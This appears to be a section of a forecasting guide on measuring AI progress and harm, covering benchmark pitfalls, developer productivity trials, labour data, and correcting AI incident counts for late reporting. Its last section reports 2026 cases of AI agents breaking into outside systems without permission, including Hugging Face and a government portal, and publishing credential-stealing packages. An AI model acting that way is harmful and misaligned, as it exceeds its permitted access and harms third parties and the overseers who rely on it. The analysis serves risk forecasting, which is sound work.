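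However, Bova generated the results from a logistic curve, so the logistic estimator had the right formula from the start. Real systems don't follow the formula as neatly, and he notes that the slopes in METR's data vary quite a lot. A shortage of long tasks also makes the logistic estimate very uncertain, even if it doesn't bias the estimate in one direction. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), which is too wide to show whether the model has crossed a 24-hour threshold.

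The seven-month doubling time is also out of date. A system with a horizon of one 40-hour week needs about 2.9 more doublings to reach Bova's threshold, which would take 20 months at his rate but only about 10 at the current one. If costs still rise in proportion to task length, a full evaluation becomes ten times as expensive every year, compared with a little over three times under his assumption. Testers' budgets would have to grow just as fast to keep the hardest tasks in the evaluation.

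### How early scores mislead

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. If a model already scores 98%, its successor can score at most two points higher, however much better it is. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added longer tasks.

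Once models nearly solve a test, companies have little reason to keep reporting it, so they replace it with a harder one. The average score in their announcements can therefore stay near 50% for years while the models improve greatly. The ECI avoids this by keeping the old scores in the calculation. Dropping a solved test is particularly unhelpful for dangerous capabilities, because researchers often still need to know when cheaper or freely downloadable models will pass it too.

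A benchmark's answers can appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which most leading companies used to report scores. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop publishing scores on it and advised others to stop too. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it did not specify.

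About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, have flawed tests, so a model that solved only the sound problems would score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that engineers considered almost impossible. Because contamination raises scores while flawed tests lower them, a gain of a few points near the top could reflect better programming, better recall of the test problems or both.

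OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. OpenAI later reported that the best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited that benchmark too, found about 30% of the tasks broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If 30% were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either by guessing or remembering what the tests checked for, or because the tests were too easy to pass. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not name another replacement. Forecasters therefore have to revise how they interpret the scores of every model that took the test, months after those scores came out.

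Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, the opposite of contamination's effect. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through its instructions, tools and software scaffold (the program that lets it act step by step). When METR reran the same tasks on new testing software, o3's estimated horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of that is random variation, but o3 scored significantly worse with the new software. A user who finds a better scaffold after release can get better results from a model than the testers did.

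### Scores as an early indicator of harm

The case for treating scores as an early warning is strongest when a harm requires a particular capability. A failed test is then more informative than a passed one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to a certain AI-enabled disaster within two years. If the disaster is coming, there is a 95% chance that the best models already have the capability it requires. If it is not coming, the chance is still 60%, because a capability often exists without causing a disaster. The table shows how a test result should move the estimate for a perfect test and for two imperfect ones. (All the numbers are invented.)

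| Test | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 15% | 1.4% |
| Weak elicitation: 30% of capable models fail | 15% | 6.0% |
| Contamination: 30% of incapable models pass | 13% | 1.4% |

When testers make little effort to draw out a model's abilities, a failed test is much less reassuring, but a pass means the same thing. Contamination, where the model has seen test material in training, weakens only the evidence from a pass. Before lowering a risk estimate because a model failed, a forecaster should therefore check how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

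Scores can also be direct evidence about risk when the danger is the speed of progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Her evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgement properly. In a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Changing the tasks in version 1.1 had shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth with no change in the models,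 so any threshold for the speed of progress should specify which tests count.

The main objection to benchmarks is that their tasks are cleaner than real work. METR's original tasks, for example, have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the newer Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on several measures since 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

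Data from inside the companies point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared such internal data with the benchmark trend. The time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from ECI scores, which may explain part of the gap. Employees may also keep the easy work for themselves or hand over the hardest, which would distort the comparison. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to adjust risk estimates less after a surprising benchmark result when the harm would take weeks of messy, unsupervised work.

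Test scores are more informative about harms that resemble the tests. An attempt to break into a computer system either works or doesn't, so developers can train models on it with automatic feedback, as they do for programming. Scores on realistic hacking tests are probably a much better guide to hacking risk than to the risk that an AI system runs a long political manipulation campaign. But once most leading models can pass a hacking test, another pass should barely change the risk estimate.

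## Data on use, productivity and jobs

Evidence about AI use and its effects comes from company accounts, surveys, trials, payroll records and GDP, listed roughly from the shortest delay to the longest.

### Revenue and usage logs

Anthropic's first revenue figure for July to September 2026 came out about two weeks after the quarter ended. It was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Fuller accounts, which the company filed on 2 November, raised the figure by less than 1%, to $16.95 billion. That was about twelve times the revenue of a year earlier (MarketWatch, 2026, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*). But quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Outsiders have these numbers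 only because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Revenue is a rough measure of exposure. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens, the small units of text that its models process. If the price per token halves while revenue doubles, token use has quadrupled. Revenue also doesn't show what the tokens were used for. A customer who has contracts summarised may pay as much as one who lets agents act freely on its servers.

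Combined revenue can also grow faster each year when every company is growing at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

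Usage logs would be more informative, but the companies hold them and choose what to publish. Some evidence of use is public. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, made about 4% of the commits (saved changes to code) in February on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. This figure leaves out code that people write with AI and submit under their own names.

### Adoption surveys

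Surveys take longer, and their results depend heavily on the question. Bengio and colleagues report that over half of the professional developers who answered a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used AI tools regularly. Yet the US Census Bureau, which surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks, found that fewer than 10% of firms were using AI in August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023.

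Developers adopted AI unusually early, which explains part of the gap. The bureau also asked about AI used to produce goods or services, so a firm whose staff used a chatbot only for emails could answer no. It also counted firms rather than workers. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't, adoption is 10% when counted by firm and 91% when weighted by employment.

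A yes-or-no question also misses growth among people who already use AI. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year after that August, but a share that starts near 10% can grow only about tenfold before it reaches 100%. The number of tasks people hand over to AI agents is much more useful for estimating harm from those agents than the number of people who have ever handed one over.

### METR's two trials of programmers

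Trials can show whether AI speeds up work. METR ran the best-known one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they meant to do on projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences in task difficulty explain the result, but the study covers only a small group of experts working on familiar code.

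METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

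The later figures point to a speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Some developers ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took.

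Suppose AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If developers keep half of those 40 tasks out of the trial, it contains 80 tasks and finds a saving of 12.5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found an overall speed-up of about 6%. To test how much selection could matter, it then adjusted for selection using deliberately high values, which raised the estimate to about 20%. Neither figure covers developers who had refused to join the experiment.

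METR's early-2025 result may well have been right about the tools available then. The developers in the study mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a time horizon about five times as long as 3.7 Sonnet's, so anyone who cited the 19% slowdown in February 2026 as a fact about current AI was describing much weaker models. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

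A forecaster should use the trial to revise the estimate for spring 2025, then add uncertainty when carrying that estimate forward, as with the late audit in the earlier example. The published interval of 2% to 39% covers chance variation among tasks and developers, but not later changes in the tools. This kind of trial also gets harder to run as AI gets more useful, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it.

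### AI research inside Anthropic

AI companies use their own models early and heavily, so large productivity effects will probably show up there first. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own figures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey gave an average productivity uplift of 4x. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that number in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and wanted to know what the staff had been asked and how long they had spent answering. METR (2026) had similar objections to the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample. Such doubts are reasonable, since the developers in the 2025 trial thought they were faster when they were slower.

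Output figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues dispute his conclusion.

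METR's staff then looked much more closely, examining Anthropic's internal data and holding about fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

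The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

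METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.7 or 1.8 times the old rate, depending on whether the effects of the different causes multiply or add.

This sounds modest beside the staff's own impressions. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, showed that the two figures can fit together. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, and AI helps mainly with the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling of progress a year. To go from two doublings to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three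 times as fast. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally:

speed of finding better methods = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, tripling the speed requires nine times the labour. Cotra also allowed for new ideas getting harder to find and arrived at a labour uplift of roughly 10. The match with the polls is weak support because staff answered them with emoji reactions and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

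### Why outsiders see internal use late and in part

Anthropic's employees can use a model before its release, and some models are never released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at the public models could infer a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more plausible.

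Companies also decide how to describe what they know. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public did not learn until 5 November, from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. The delay was nearly four months and could have been longer without an outside review.

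According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence because the details could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, but it means evidence is more likely to stay hidden when it shows something important about how to make faster progress. As with unpublished benchmark scores, a forecaster can't treat these gaps as random.

The public figures alone are consistent with any estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. Moving closer to 2 requires trusting METR's judgement. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions, but it depends on companies for future access, as Bot Mutiny notes. Its assessment still has some value as evidence, and it was the biggest single reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

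### Young workers and the labour market

The most detailed early evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. In August 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records from the US payroll company ADP. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen comparably.

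Two other studies from 2025 found no abrupt change in the labor market. The Budget Lab at Yale University compared changes in the mix of US occupations since the release of ChatGPT with changes after the arrival of computers and the internet. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours.

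| Study | Data | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Millions of US workers, to July 2025 | Changes of a few per cent in narrow groups |
| Budget Lab | US household survey, to mid-2025 | Large shifts between occupations |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, 2023–2024 | Average changes in pay or hours above about 1% |

Sample size explains much of the apparent conflict. Suppose a household survey includes 500 young workers in highly exposed jobs each month. Chance alone can easily move that count by 12% between two months, so a real fall of 13% would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 50,000 such workers in a payroll file, chance moves the count by only about 1%. If these workers hold 1.5% of all jobs, a 13% fall removes 0.2% of total employment, far too little to noticeably change the national mix of occupations.

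Even a precise count doesn't establish the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back on hiring before AI tools could do much of a junior programmer's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, but a firm short of money may cut junior posts first, which that adjustment would miss. The Danish result covers chatbots up to 2024 and so excludes the agents of 2026. None of the three studies can show how current models are affecting jobs.

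### Slow adoption or overstated benchmarks

GDP is the slowest and least sensitive measure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion at an annual rate. Even if all of it counted as US output, it would be roughly 0.2% of a US economy of more than $30 trillion. The first and second official estimates of a quarter's growth usually differ by more than that. Weak effects on GDP are therefore compatible with very different views of how useful AI is.

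One explanation is that adoption takes time. The economic historian Paul David made this case about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. At first, owners used them to turn the old central shafts. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Companies may need to reorganise in a similar way before AI agents save them much.

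The other explanation is that benchmarks overstate usefulness. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an agent's code often passed automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. If people have to check and repair most of what an agent produces, the agent may save them little time even if it scores well. Rapid revenue growth is evidence against the strongest version of this view, but it isn't decisive because customers can misjudge whether a tool helps. The developers METR studied were convinced that tools had helped them when the tools had slowed them down.

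Data on experienced users would separate the two explanations best:

| Evidence | If adoption is slow | If benchmarks overstate usefulness | When it could exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with experienced users on real work | Large gains | Small gains | Late 2027 for the agents of 2026 |
| Spending by long-standing customers | Keeps growing | Falls after early experiments | Quarterly from early 2027, if companies publish it |
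| The same firms before and after reorganising | Gains grow after reorganising | Little change | Around 2028 |

These dates are estimates based on how long such work has usually taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Payroll and tax records take longer to use because researchers have to get access to them and link them to each firm's use of AI.

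Suppose a forecaster considers the two explanations equally likely. Weak GDP growth might have a 90% chance under slow adoption and 95% if benchmarks overstate usefulness, which moves the second explanation only from 50% to 51%. A good trial that finds almost no gain among experienced users might have a 20% chance under slow adoption and 70% under overstated benchmarks. That would move it to 78%. (These probabilities are invented.)

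Slow adoption would mean that exposure could still rise a lot, so today's low number of harms from ordinary business use would be a poor guide to the number in 2030. Overstated benchmarks would justify a lower estimate for harms that require long, unsupervised work. Neither explanation is very reassuring about deliberate misuse, because a criminal group can adopt a new hacking tool within days and do damage with it even if businesses change little and GDP doesn't rise.

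## Incident reports and the correction for late reporting

A record of actual harm could settle many questions that benchmarks and productivity trials leave open. But the newest part of the record is always incomplete because some incidents haven't been reported yet. Insurers have the same problem with claims for recent accidents, as do epidemiologists with recent infections. Both use past reporting delays to estimate how many reports are missing.

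### The reporting triangle

Suppose a database sorts AI incidents by the quarter in which they happened, and a forecaster notes the totals at the end of every quarter. After three quarters, the notes look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Quarter of the incident | Total at the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Second | 50 | 90 | |
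| Third | 60 | | |

Statisticians call this a reporting triangle. The blank cells are totals that don't exist yet. Compared at the same age, the three quarters' totals rose from 40 to 50 to 60. The latest totals are 80, 90 and 60, so incidents seem to have fallen by a third in the third quarter, but the earlier quarters' incidents have had longer to come to light. The first quarter's have had half a year longer than the third's.

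The simplest correction, which insurers call the chain-ladder method, measures how much a total has usually grown from one column to the next:

growth over the first extra quarter = (70 + 90) / (40 + 50) = 1.78

growth over the second extra quarter = 80 / 70 = 1.14

The second quarter's total still has one step to go, and the third quarter's has two:

second quarter: 90 × 1.14 = 103

third quarter: 60 × 1.78 × 1.14 = 122

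The corrected totals are 80, 103 and 122, so incidents rose by about half while the latest counts appeared to fall.

These totals are uncertain because the factor of 1.14 comes from a single quarter. If five fewer late reports had arrived, the corrected totals would be 96 and 114. The method also assumes that no reports arrive after two extra quarters. It predicts only what this database will eventually list, so the corrected totals still omit harms that never become public. It is useless for very rare events, because multiplying a first count of zero by any growth factor still gives zero. The earlier calculation about silence works better for those events.

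### Right truncation

Right truncation occurs when a dataset is missing recent events because they have not yet been reported. It makes recent counts too low and makes reporting delays look shorter than they are.

The growth factors imply that only 49% of incidents become public in the quarter they occur. The share among the triangle's reports so far is higher, at 150 of 230, or 65%, because the third quarter's later reports haven't arrived yet and all 60 of its current reports came in the same quarter as the incident. A forecaster who used 65% would scale those 60 reports up to 92. Using the inflated shares throughout, the forecaster would get totals of 80, 94 and 92, and would miss most of the rise.

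The same thing happens in real data. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* describes how databases of cyber incidents give a false impression of falling numbers in recent years, and notes that reporting delays differ between industries. A single growth factor for all AI incidents would therefore be inaccurate whenever the mix of incidents changed. If harms that surface slowly, such as biased credit scoring, became a larger share of the total, the correction would be too small.

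### When reporting habits change

The chain-ladder method assumes that this quarter's incidents are reported at the same pace as earlier ones. If companies have started to report faster, the 60 reports for the third quarter might already cover most of a true total of 75, but the method would still estimate 122.

At the end of the third quarter, nobody can tell from the triangle alone whether incidents rose or companies reported them sooner. It is much easier to tell a quarter later, when the third quarter's total should be about 107 if incidents really rose, and might be about 70 if companies only reported sooner. A forecaster who can't wait has to find out whether companies have changed how they report, for example because of a new law or a lawsuit.

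One-off searches, such as Anthropic's July 2026 review of its old test runs, cause a different error. Adding the incidents they uncover to the triangle raises the growth factor for every later quarter, as if a similar search would happen each time. It is better to count these incidents in the quarter they happened but leave them out of the growth factors, unless such searches have become routine.

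Editors can also change a series by looking harder. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, compared with the 108 in Atherton's earlier roundup for November to January. That is an increase of 37%, but many of the incidents were old. The dates of the first 100 incidents on the May–July list are as follows:

| Date of the incident | Number |
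|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 28 |
| January to April 2026 | 29 |
| Before 2026 | 40 |
| No date given | 3 |

The oldest of the 148 is dated January 2020. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Each incident therefore needs three dates: when it happened, when somebody first reported it and when it entered the database. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of the gap between the first two. Right truncation also affects this chart. In December 2026, no incident from June can have a recorded lag of more than about six months, so average lags for recent incidents will look short. To build a triangle, a forecaster also needs the third date, or copies of the database saved at regular intervals.

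### Self-driving cars

The best test of an AI incident database so far covers self-driving car collisions, because California keeps an official record of them. Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Sophia Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports.

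The mean reporting lag for the 75 incidents in the database is 170 days, which is somewhat misleading because a few very late reports pull it up. The researchers' fitted delay curve has a median of only about 17 days, but one incident in ten takes more than 15 months to be reported. Multiplying all recent counts by a factor based on an average delay would therefore be a mistake, since most of the missing reports from last month will arrive soon and a few will take years.

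The researchers corrected the database counts for delay and used them to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". They then did the same with the official collision reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

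kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The news record differs from the official one mainly because it contains a different selection of events, so a reporting triangle, which corrects only for late reports, can't turn one into the other. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The news record had no incidents in more than half of the months, while the official record had at least one collision in every month.

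Part of the mismatch arises because the 75 incidents included Teslas with a human supervising and some events outside California, neither of which belongs in the state's record. With at most four incidents a month, the phases also depend heavily on chance. But the data on most other kinds of AI incident are no better, and there is usually no official record to check them against.

Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven. The raw count was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per million miles fell. They take this to mean that growth in driving explains the number of incidents. But the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

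They then tried reading the reports instead. Somebody who knows the industry can pick out three turning points from the database: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. The researchers also consider two of these among the most important shifts in the official data. They conclude that experts should decide which phase a risk is in, using the statistics as one input.

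This is a reasonable conclusion, but the exercise is weak evidence for it. The researchers had already analysed the official data, and anyone who knows the industry would remember what happened to Cruise. A proper test would have experts classify a less familiar risk before they see the official figures.

### Deepfakes

No official record exists for deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The median reporting lag has been one day since 2021, so late reporting matters much less for deepfakes than for self-driving cars. Because of this difference, a shared correction for all AI incidents would work badly.

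The raw count stayed near zero until 2022 and surged in 2023. The researchers adjusted it for press and public attention, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of deepfake tools, measured by GitHub stars on eight software projects. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, a year before the raw count did, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump remained when they varied the model's settings.

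But GitHub stars are a poor measure of how many people make deepfakes, because people can star a project they never use, and a criminal can use one every day without starring it. The adjusted series therefore shows that reports grew faster than interest in the tools, not that harm per use increased.

The researchers also used their judgement to choose the final label. The six-phase rules classified the period after March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", meaning that the harm had become routine but controls were containing it. The researchers changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had broadly reduced deepfakes. Their reason is plausible, but a reader who saw only the label might think it came from the data.

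In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale. Both were based on the same incidents, so a forecaster who treated them as separate evidence would have counted those incidents twice.

### Dividing by exposure

Even a complete count depends on exposure, so it can rise while AI systems become safer. Suppose the incidents in the triangle all involved AI agents, and that the agents' use doubled over the three quarters:

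| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest count | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Corrected total | 80 | 103 | 122 |
| Tasks (millions) | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Latest count per million tasks | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrected total per million tasks | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.1 |

Total harm rose by about half, but harm per task fell by about a quarter. Without the correction for late reports, that fall would look much larger than it was. Which figure matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two agents needs the rate per task, and a government planning emergency services needs the total.

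Exposure figures are hard to find. The OECD notes on its incident monitor that AI incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share helps separate incidents from the general growth in AI coverage, but news articles don't measure how much AI is used.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate both harm and exposure for chatbots and self-harm. They asked how many conversations there were each year in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They then compared 2024 with 2025. The answer depended enormously on the source and the way of counting:

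| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all harms counted | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual harms without duplicates | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The jump to more than 10,000 comes almost entirely from two composite reports, which describe many cases at once. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The other assessed several platforms' chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Together they outweigh all the individual cases in the database combined, so a forecaster who added up the harms would mostly be measuring whether such a report came out that year.

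For the estimate from usage data, the researchers started with the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From other OpenAI data, they estimated that 60% of the responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave:

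2024: 2.4 million undesirable responses / 4 million conversations = 60%

2025: 4 million undesirable responses / 12 million conversations = 33%

Total harm rose by two thirds, while harm per conversation fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they put the probability of "mitigating" at 59% and of "escalating" at 10%. They put the probability that at least one of the trends was too small to count as a rise or a fall at 32%.

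An error in the 0.15% figure would cancel out of the rate if it was the same in both years. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's measurements of its own models, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI also tested the models on especially difficult conversations, so the true share of undesirable responses was probably lower in both years. These percentages measure undesirable responses rather than injuries. The estimate is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT improved, but weaker evidence about chatbots as a whole, especially the AI companions popular with teenagers.

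The method works less well for deliberate attacks, because criminals don't publish how often they try and failed attempts mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### The 2026 break-ins and when they became public

Several times in 2026, AI agents entered or tried to enter real outside systems without permission, most often during tests. Where the detection date is unclear, the table gives the latest possible date. The table draws on the disclosures described earlier, the San Francisco news site Mission Local, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), and *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026).

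| Case | Event | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | June to July | OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May | 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | After 23 July, in a search of old tests | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Agents linked to OpenAI took over a German website | May | By 4 September | 4 September, by Reuters |
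| An Anthropic model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a real US government website | May and August | By October | October, by Anthropic |
| Agents tested by Trajectory Labs tried to break into Epoch AI's website | Late October | By 13 November | 13 November, by both organisations |

The damage seems to have been limited in most of these cases. For example, the State Department processed none of the visa applications, and nobody was harmed in the Epoch AI case. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious and involved about 700 agents. Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access by its models.

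LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two further incidents involving OpenAI. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. The second incident, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light after the Hugging Face case.

The reporting lags run from about two weeks to five months. The break-in at Hugging Face happened after 9 July, so OpenAI disclosed it within 12 days, although there had been warning signs since May. The first visa applications took about five months to become public. A monthly count of disclosures would show a sudden wave of incidents starting in late July, but the known cases date back to April, and several had happened before OpenAI's announcement.

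If a similar incident happened in September and takes five months to come out, the public will hear of it in February 2027. A low number of known autumn incidents in early December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that companies have fixed the problem. We can't use a triangle to estimate the number of missing incidents either, because there are too few cases and the disclosures in July and August prompted companies to search for more. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly found similar cases at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

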